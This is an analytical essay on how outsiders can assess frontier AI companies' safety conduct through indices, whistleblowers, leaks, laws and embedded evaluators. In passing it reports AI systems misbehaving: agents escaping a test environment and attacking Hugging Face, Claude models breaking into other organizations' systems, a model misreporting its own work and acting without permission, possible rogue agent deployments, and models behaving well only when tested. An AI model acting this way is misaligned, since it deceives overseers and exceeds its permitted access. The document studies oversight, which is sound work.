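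Even then, the best firms sometimes don't publicize their ratings. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), a Columbia Law School site on business law, describes research by Luca and Smith, who found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and middling ones the most likely. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson and colleagues found that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them, while fairly good ones did so to distinguish themselves from worse ones. A firm with a strong reputation may feel it has nothing to prove, or that advertising a good grade would make it look anxious.

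An AI company with a good record may still decline to report on itself. Anthropic has the highest grade in the AI Safety Index, yet it didn't prepare a report for the transparency index in 2025. Its reasons aren't known. A grader who took this as a bad sign would have been mistaken, because when the researchers collected the information themselves, Anthropic came second among the six companies they had scored in all three editions. Companies that declined altogether also gave reasons unrelated to bad news. One said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

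A company's silence about a safety fact is stronger evidence of carelessness when more careful companies publish that fact. Suppose that 80% of careful companies publish it and 10% of careless ones do. Then 20% of the careful and 90% of the careless are silent, so silence multiplies the odds that a company is careless by 4.5. If only 30% of careful companies publish the fact, and still 10% of careless ones, silence multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. If no company publishes it, silence doesn't help distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

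By this standard, the Index rightly penalizes some omissions harshly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all publish tests of whether their models could help with biological or chemical weapons. The Institute found no mention of such tests for DeepSeek's, Alibaba's or Mistral's flagship models, and because five competitors publish them, the omission counts heavily against these three companies. The Institute is also right not to grade companies on how much they spend protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

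The grades do less to reward candor. Z.ai told the Institute in its survey that it had commissioned no outside safety tests before releasing its model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer, and the Institute found no public mention of such tests. All four got an F for risk assessment, and Z.ai's overall score was practically the same as Alibaba's. The companies differ in many other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, these grades give a company with embarrassing answers little reason to reply. To encourage companies to disclose even unflattering answers, graders would have to score an honest "no" clearly higher than no answer.

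Reviewers also disagreed about what to do with missing evidence. In the governance domain, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which all got an F. Others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. The lack of reports could mean that the companies treat critics well, that critics are afraid to speak, or that reporters aren't looking.

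A company's silence is especially hard to interpret in China, where companies often answer to regulators instead of making voluntary promises to the public. Chinese law requires security assessments before some AI services launch, and the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules to help them make allowances. But according to that summary, no binding national rule explicitly covers frontier risks such as biological weapons, so unpublished filings are a weak reason to assume that DeepSeek or Alibaba has run the tests missing from its public documents.

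### How far to trust the graders

The Future of Life Institute's grades depend on what companies publish, and the Institute admits that they may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as a company's safety culture. It regards good results on standard safety tests as a minimum, because the tests miss harms such as chatbots encouraging self-harm. It also accepts that reviewers' backgrounds affect their judgment, and that letting reviewers choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how inconsistent they are. For example, a C could mean that every reviewer chose C or that they split between A and F.

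The reviewers' opinions are a related concern. Axios notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several prominent members of the panel share its worries. If strict reviewers mark every company down equally, the grades are too low but the ranking is still sound. But strictness could also affect the ranking, because some indicators concern policy views. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, until scientists agree that it is safe. A company might take every precaution and still oppose a ban. This indicator can't have mattered much, though, because Z.ai's chief executive was the only one of the nine to sign.

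Agreement between graders is reassuring only if they work independently. Both the Institute and SaferAI put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. The Institute's reviewers did their own scoring, but SaferAI supplied the indicators for the Institute's safety frameworks domain and shared its evidence. The Institute also used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. An error in the shared material could affect more than one ranking.

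Graders who disagree are usually measuring different things. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Institute also put Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they read only the companies' frameworks, and Meta's describes in more detail how a disaster might happen and commits the company more firmly to monitoring its models after release. The other two graders also counted things like safety research and system cards, where Google DeepMind does better. SaferAI's ranking is therefore more useful for comparing how clear the companies' promises are, and the Institute's is better for an overall impression.

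Graders who publish their evidence let others find their mistakes. The Institute's evidence sheet gives Google's Gemini an average of 0.87 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford, but also lists a score of 0.00 on one of the five, a test of social bias. The average is correct only if that zero is left out. Including it would lower the average to about 0.70. Gemini may have failed the test for some technical reason, in which case leaving it out was sensible. But anyone comparing Gemini's average with the others should know that it covers four tests instead of five.

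Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalizes companies that release their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. It argued that businesses using such models can add whatever safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine the models instead of trusting a few companies to decide in private what is safe. Mistral has a point about some indicators, because no company can monitor copies of a model that run on other people's computers.

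But this doesn't explain most of Mistral's result. The company promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework and still hasn't, whereas Meta published one while it was releasing open models. Mistral's flagship also had the lowest average of the eight companies with results on HELM Safety, 0.67. Those scores come from running the models, so they don't depend on what a company discloses. Alibaba, which discloses little about its risk assessments, had the highest average, 0.98.

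Keeping grades up to date is difficult. By the summer of 2026, AI Lab Watch had not been updated since September 2025, and the Institute's staff had to add newer research to its records themselves. The Index appears twice a year, but its July 2026 edition was out of date within weeks. At least two of the four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems had happened before the Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3. Anthropic had not yet found them, and it received the best grade of the nine companies for current harms, a domain that includes major safety incidents.

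OpenAI's case is more troubling for anyone who relies on the public record. The Institute ranked it first for risk assessment, partly because of its broad range of tests. In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet from the test environment they later escaped. The reviewers received their evidence a few days later and could not have learned about this from it.

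## The case for relying on insiders, leaks and reporters

OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until August. No system card or grade disclosed it sooner. An employee who told a reporter in June would have warned outsiders two months earlier.

Many facts about safety conduct leave no trace outside the company. If a manager waives a test, the released model looks the same as if the test had been run and found nothing. Only the people involved know who objected and what answer they got. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people in the industry who want to flag risks, argues that many of the risks from AI will be visible only to insiders. Companies also can't edit what insiders tell reporters, whereas they can edit system cards and survey answers.

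### What insiders have revealed

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign *non-disparagement agreements*, promises never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman apologized and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then began releasing former employees from the agreements.

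Before the report, outsiders might have taken the lack of criticism from former staff as weak evidence that those people were content when they left. The report showed that some of them had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, and that the agreements had forbidden them to mention it.

In June, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using such agreements to block criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach directors and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They wrote about why outsiders heard so little, and disclosed little about any particular model or decision.

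In July, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such disclosures, and published its whistleblowing policy a few months later. Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements the same month as the complaint, according to the Future of Life Institute. Outsiders who grade companies on the public record can't yet point to an equally concrete change in company practice.

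The New Yorker's investigation of Altman, published in April 2026, went further into how OpenAI makes decisions. Its reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, say in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they spoke with more than a hundred people. They also obtained two sets of documents. One was about seventy pages of internal messages that Ilya Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, assembled in 2023 to show his fellow directors why Altman shouldn't run the company. The other was a set of notes that Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, had kept on his disputes with Altman.

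The reporters found a long series of alleged small deceptions, some about safety requirements, rather than a single damning document. The most useful episode for judging safety conduct took place in India, where Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT without completing a required safety review. Altman briefed OpenAI's board for many hours without mentioning this. One director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the reporters on the record that the breach was more or less ignored. A reader of OpenAI's published documents could have learned that the review existed, but not that a partner hadn't completed it or that the directors hadn't been told.

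Much of the rest of the article was already known. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found its account of Altman's brief dismissal in 2023 consistent with earlier reporting, with a handful of meaningful new details. Mowshowitz, a severe critic of Altman, still thought the article sometimes framed events to look suspicious. The article also carried testimony that OpenAI's Superalignment safety team received far less than the 20% of the company's compute it had been promised.

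Lawsuits can force out material that no source would volunteer. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded its competitor xAI, sued Altman and the company over its move away from nonprofit status, and the case went to trial in 2026. The exhibits included private notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote during the early arguments about becoming a business. In October 2025, Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots in his memo about Altman came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The memo is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems, because a reader might have counted Sutskever and Murati as separate witnesses.

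Court exhibits have dates, and the other side can challenge them. But lawyers pick them to win a case, and this case was about OpenAI's corporate structure. Neither side had much reason to present evidence about how the company tested its models unless that helped its argument.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article by Zeff (2026), reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders could not have discovered this decision by testing a product. The model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might have been unsafe.

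This was hardly a leak against OpenAI's wishes, however, since Zeff had interviewed Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, on the record. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The news was also flattering in some ways, since it showed OpenAI giving up a launch for safety. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that the news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. An "exclusive" can also come from the company itself, as when OpenAI gave Axios the August exclusive about Astra's hacking ability.

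### Why these accounts can mislead

People who resign over safety aren't a random sample of a company's staff, and those who stay have a reason to defend their work. After the New Yorker article appeared, a member of OpenAI's alignment team who posts as roon replied that the team still existed and was among the company's largest research programs. Roon is well placed to know this but has an interest in saying it.

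Money and contracts discourage insiders from speaking. OpenAI can dismiss most of its employees at any time, as Transformer points out, and staff who own shares lose money if bad news lowers the company's value. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses may limit some public disclosures, but not reports to regulators or within the company. It also said it now uses non-disparagement clauses only when both sides agree not to criticize each other.

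Meta enforces its agreements more aggressively. An arbitrator has barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Anyone at Meta considering speaking about AI can see that criticism might bring similar penalties, even though this dispute isn't about AI safety.

Several of the best-informed witnesses against OpenAI now compete with it. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Sutskever and Murati have each founded an AI company. A document's date can help show whether that rivalry influenced it. Amodei wrote notes about Altman before Anthropic existed, so commercial rivalry can't explain them, although a struggle for influence inside OpenAI might.

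Rivals also feed stories to reporters. Farrow received nearly a dozen calls from officials, investors and competitors repeating damaging claims about Altman's private life, and some of the material came from intermediaries of Musk. Many people in the industry had treated the claims as common knowledge, but Farrow and Marantz found no evidence for them after months of checking. A rumor's spread is therefore weak evidence that it is true, and testimony is more reliable once a careful reporter has checked it.

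An insider's grievance makes their account harder to judge, but it doesn't make the account false. OpenAI fired an executive in January 2026, citing sexual discrimination, after she had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The order of events doesn't show whether her opposition contributed to her firing. A Google sales employee in London claimed that the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager. A judge rejected all her claims, including the one about retaliation, although Google did dismiss the manager for gross misconduct.

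Insiders often know only part of a story. Someone on a testing team may know that a manager canceled a test but not that another team had already run an equivalent one. Sutskever testified that he had believed what Murati told him without checking with some of the people it concerned.

Outsiders could verify only part of Amodei's account of OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with another project, and help it instead, if that project came close to building highly capable AI safely. Amodei told the New Yorker that he found a provision in the deal letting Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone, and that Altman denied it was there until Amodei read it aloud. Anyone with the contract can check whether the provision exists, but the only evidence of the denial is the memory of those present, and Altman doesn't remember it.

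Anonymity protects sources but prevents readers from judging their motives. Reporters usually know who the source is and can allow for a grudge, so readers partly rely on the reporters' judgment. An anonymous claim is more useful when it describes an event that someone could confirm or disprove. The New Yorker quoted an unnamed board member who said Altman was "unconstrained by truth", an opinion that no document could settle. An unnamed source who gives the date of a skipped test is more likely to be caught if the claim is false.

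Several reports may come from one source. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, credited the New York Times for the news. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, credited the Wall Street Journal. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to OpenAI. The details come largely from OpenAI's account of its own tests, so the five articles were little better as evidence than one. Their wording also differed on whether the model might still come out. Zeff described the release as scrapped, and the Associated Press described it as delayed.

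Reporters also watch some companies much more closely than others. The Future of Life Institute's evidence on how companies treat internal critics includes several disputes at OpenAI, Google and Meta but none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Even when a company does leak, the leaks may not be about severe risk. Documents leaked from xAI to Business Insider in 2025 concerned a project in which xAI asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to train Grok. That was a reasonable thing to complain about, but the documents don't show whether xAI tests its models for dangerous abilities.

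### How the companies answer

OpenAI and its executives have usually disputed particular accounts rather than dismissing insiders in general. Altman told the New Yorker that he didn't recall some conversations and that others had gone differently. He also acknowledged a tendency to please people and said he had changed over time.

One dispute is over how seriously OpenAI, in its early years, took a plan to raise money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against each other. According to WNYC Studios, the company says this was one of many ideas it considered for a time, and Brockman says he wasn't serious. Several participants and documents from the time indicate that the executives became more excited about the plan. They abandoned it after several employees talked about quitting. If that account is right, insiders stopped a reckless plan years before any outsider heard of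 it.

OpenAI has sometimes answered with documents. According to notes from the time, former director Holden Karnofsky voted against the company's change to a partly for-profit structure, but the official record lists an abstention. OpenAI replied that several employees remember Karnofsky abstaining, and it supplied the minutes, but these can't settle the dispute because their accuracy is in question.

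A better general defense would be that Sutskever selected his seventy pages from years of messages to build a case. A determined colleague could probably compile an unflattering file on many chief executives. To show that Altman was unusually deceptive, a reporter would have to search equally hard for the same things at other companies, and nobody has published such a comparison. This defense works well against the accumulation of small incidents, but much less well against the skipped review in India, which would be a serious lapse even on its own.

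### How far one report should move a reader

An invented example shows how to weigh an anonymous report. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company skipped a safety test it had promised to run. A newspaper then quotes an unnamed employee who says the company skipped it. Suppose such a story would appear in 30% of cases where the company skipped the test. It would also appear in 5% of cases where the company ran the test, because some sources are mistaken or hold a grudge.

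The story is therefore six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The reader began with odds of 1 to 4 that the company had skipped the test. Multiplying by six gives odds of 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%. The table continues the example with more invented numbers.

| What the reader learns | Chance of this if the company skipped the test | Chance of this if it ran the test | Reader's estimate afterwards |
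|---|---|---|---|
| One anonymous report | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| A second outlet then quotes the same employee | 80% | 75% | 62% |
| Instead, a second employee with separate knowledge comes forward | 30% | 5% | 90% |
| No report, at a company that reporters follow closely | 70% | 95% | 16% |
| No report, at a company that reporters ignore | 97% | 99.5% | 20% |

After the first report, the claim is more likely true than not, but it could still easily be false. The result depends heavily on how often false stories appear. If that rate were 15% instead of 5%, the same report would raise the estimate only to 33%.

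A second outlet that relies on the same employee adds almost nothing, because someone who has misled one reporter will probably mislead the next. Two employees who heard the same rumor are barely better than one. A second person who independently witnessed the decision adds much more, and so would a message recording it, since forgeries are rare.

The absence of leaks is weak evidence of good conduct, even at a company that reporters watch closely. In the example, it lowers the estimate from 20% to 16%. At a company that reporters ignore, it barely changes the estimate. The Future of Life Institute counts few leaks as a sign of a healthy company, reasoning that managers deal with concerns before anyone needs to go outside. That may be true of some companies, but employees also keep quiet when they are afraid.

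A company's reply to a damaging story can be stronger evidence than a second report. A confirmation, such as OpenAI's about GPT-6.1 Astra, nearly settles whether the story is true, because companies seldom admit to problems they don't have. A bare denial is weak evidence, since most companies would deny a damaging story whether or not it was true.

### Which whistleblowing policies outsiders can read

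If a company's whistleblowing policy lets employees raise concerns safely, outsiders have somewhat more reason to think that serious problems would come to light, and so to treat an absence of reports as evidence that there are none. The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' policies on 29 points drawn from international standards and the particular risks of AI. It used public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gave zero where it had no information.

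| Company | What outsiders can read | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Its Raising Concerns Policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | Summary in its code of conduct, and a harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | A brief statement that staff have protections | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Code of ethics | 0.5 |
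| Mistral | A statement that it has a policy | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing found | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | Nothing found | 0.0 |

OpenAI was the first of these companies to publish its whistleblowing policy. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that Anthropic still had no public policy but planned to share more. Anthropic published one the next month. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework. Anthropic hasn't published its broader internal policy.

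OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers anything that might break the law or company policy or create a serious risk to society. It offers anonymous channels and forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith. Transformer had found the previous version general and short on specific protections, and wondered how much of it was public relations. AIWI reviewed that version with outside experts and sent its findings to OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI published the current version in January 2026, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive among frontier companies. Outsiders could criticize the old policy in such detail because OpenAI had published it.

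The Institute nevertheless put OpenAI third, although the top three scores are so close that their order means little. Google DeepMind's place just above OpenAI is harder to defend as a guide for outsiders, because it depends largely on survey answers about a policy that outsiders can't read.

The survey had 16 questions on whistleblowing. Google DeepMind and Z.ai reported no changes since the previous year and skipped the rest, so the new answers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI was the only company to earn credit for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days. But when asked which concerns its policy explicitly covers, it didn't select misleading statements to outsiders, such as regulators or evaluators, about what its AI can do. It scored 2 out of 10 for protecting people who report such deception, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each scored 10.

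This is a serious gap for anyone who judges OpenAI by its published documents, because an employee who knows that a system card is misleading is among the few people who could correct it. Other parts of the policy would probably cover some of these cases, since deceiving a regulator is often illegal, but misleading the public or an outside evaluator may not be.

All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, so frontier developers could do the same. The number of reports alone would be ambiguous, because a low number could mean few problems or little trust in the system. Figures on how many people reported anonymously, how long investigations took and how many whistleblowers later complained of retaliation would be more informative. The text of a policy isn't enough. Meta's policy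 scored reasonably well, but the Institute concluded that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### What the law protects

The signers of the 2024 letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them much, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried the signers weren't yet regulated. US securities rules already barred companies from using agreements to stop staff from reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but a dangerous model doesn't necessarily violate securities law.

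California has since filled part of this gap. SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The danger doesn't have to involve a breach of any law. SB 53 also protects these employees if they report violations of the act itself, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois has passed nearly identical protections in its own frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027.

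The California protections cover employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a suppressed test result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblowing rules to people who report breaches of the Act. Those rules also protect some disclosures to the press, for example when the public is in imminent danger or official channels have failed to act.

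SB 53 gives no comparable protection to someone who goes to a reporter, and it exempts employees' reports to the state from the public records law. An employee who takes the safest legal route may therefore prompt an investigation that the public never hears about. Better protection for reports to the state could even reduce leaks. Outsiders could then learn less about a company whose staff trust the authorities than about one whose staff trust only reporters.

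## The case for placing outside assessors inside the companies

A company can also invite outsiders in, give them access to unreleased models, internal documents and staff, and let them publish their conclusions. These assessors don't have to wait for a leak, and they don't risk their jobs by speaking. They can answer questions that no public record can settle, such as whether a promised test took place, or whether the company was as confident in the private version of a document as in the published one.

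Inviting assessors in also weakens the companies' best excuse for withholding information. Publishing a fact may help attackers or rivals, but an assessor can examine it and publish only the conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for letting evaluators in.

The older form of outside access is much shallower. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues that such tests come too late. According to its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also do harm inside the company long before its release, or behave well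 because it recognizes that it is being tested. Many risks also depend on company procedures that testing a model can't reveal, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded assessor when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

### The Frontier Risk Report

The broadest assessment of this kind so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2025) had planned to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, rather than one model at a time.

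METR began by collecting evidence. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. The evidence also included METR's own tests and incidents that companies had reported to it privately.

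METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR used the remaining material to write the public report, which came out in May. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve or block the report. A company could, for example, withhold the number of its agents that ran without monitoring, but it couldn't stop METR from concluding that monitoring was inadequate.

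METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. Someone reading only the system cards could not have reached this conclusion with much confidence, because it depended on models and monitoring systems that the public never saw. METR still had to take some things on trust, such as the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, which its *Progress Report* (2026) lists as evidence.

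### What the companies could still influence

METR states several limits of the exercise, including that any company could have withdrawn silently at any point before it approved the facts about itself. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst private reports had left, readers would have seen a report on the four safer companies and taken it as a picture of the industry. There is no evidence that this happened. The companies that stayed also had some leverage, because METR knew that a harsh private report might make one of them leave.

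The companies could also remove or anonymize facts about themselves, and METR disclosed these changes only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says the companies removed a number of interesting details that didn't meet that standard. If METR judged correctly, the deletions didn't change its conclusions, but they left readers with less evidence for disputing those conclusions.

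METR set a relatively high bar for disputing deletions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. Companies have more reason to delete embarrassing facts than flattering ones, so the deletions that METR let pass probably made the companies look better. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. That rule is reasonable if it applies equally to flattering claims, but METR doesn't mention dropping any of those for the same reason.

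All of these limits would tend to make the published picture too favorable, so the real one was probably somewhat worse. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is useful for judging the industry but gives little help in judging whether Meta is more careful than Google.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. On December 5, its website featured its investigation of the Hugging Face attack and a new assessment of Anthropic, but no second report on the four companies. METR had expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months of the first report, so its conclusion from March is a poor guide to the risk in December.

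### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also checked the arguments in several of Anthropic's risk reports. For the first review, METR (2025) read the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on sabotage and got further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model's misbehavior causing a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR worried that the model might have behaved well because it detected that Anthropic was testing it. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

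METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This is a sound reason to think the model is safe, but Anthropic couldn't have had this evidence when it decided to release the model.

METR's next review shows more clearly what an assessor can find. It examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). The model scored too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

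METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what the assessors learned from the questions Anthropic had asked 16 employees and from its answers to METR's own questions. Five of the employees had at first given an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic had disclosed this in its system card and explained that the five had meant something else or had changed their minds when it asked them again. But it told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. The correct count was therefore 15 of 16 who thought the model probably didn't meet the threshold, some only after a second conversation.

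A larger problem with the survey was that the answer implying the least risk was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. Even 16 such answers couldn't have shown that the chance was very low. METR also thought the wording might have nudged employees toward answers that made the model look less capable. It called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

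METR gave Anthropic two versions of the review on April 27. In the original, METR judged the risk report as it stood. In the updated version, it allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so it dropped one significant criticism, about the missing answer, and one minor one, but kept its criticisms of Anthropic's reasoning. METR published both versions and advised readers to use the original (METR, 2026). This was good advice, because someone who read only the updated version might think Anthropic had presented its evidence properly from the start.

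Anthropic could have vetoed this review but didn't, and it asked for no redactions. A veto would have been hard to hide because Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way. By contrast, a company could have left the Frontier Risk Report without outsiders noticing.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

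Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. It gave six METR employees company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

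OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors, each with its own project: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyzes the inner workings of AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms, and Apollo has described some of its own. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

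| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, beginning with how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | A separate project for each assessor; Transluce reviews tests for deception and similar behavior |
| Access | "Employee-like": internal tools, data and staff | Selected models, records and tests; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
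| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose that it did and whether findings depended on it | OpenAI can ask assessors to remove non-public information; they can explain how this affected their conclusions |
| Delay | METR published its autumn assessment a week after the work ended | Transluce must show OpenAI its report before release; the protocol provides for a disclosure period |
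| Payment | METR took no money but used free access to Anthropic's models | Transluce takes no money; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about internal-only models |

The access that OpenAI's program gives Transluce falls well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many records of past training and tests. But Transluce can't publish what it finds about internal-only models, even though examining such models is one of the main reasons for sending assessors inside. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

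The OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee will also receive Transluce's findings, without redactions, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee directly. An OpenAI director once learned of a skipped safety review only because an employee pulled her aside. Directors who hear from an assessor depend less on chance conversations to learn of such problems.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine, among other things, whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control and whether models have tried to do so during internal use. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand that Apollo delete a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

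But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had canceled a test, Apollo might have to leave that out, while a reporter who heard the same story could print it. Apollo can at least say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and a reader could take several such refusals as a warning.

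METR's first project at OpenAI concerns misbehavior during the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's project is less useful to outsiders because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work, but welcomes the program as a whole because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

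Other critics told NPR that the restrictions would keep assessors from finding things they hadn't thought to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantive. An employee who wants to report a manager is unlikely to accept that. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

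The companies do have a legitimate reason to limit access, because every outsider who holds their secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. This risk justifies making assessors work on company equipment, but not controlling which employees they talk to.

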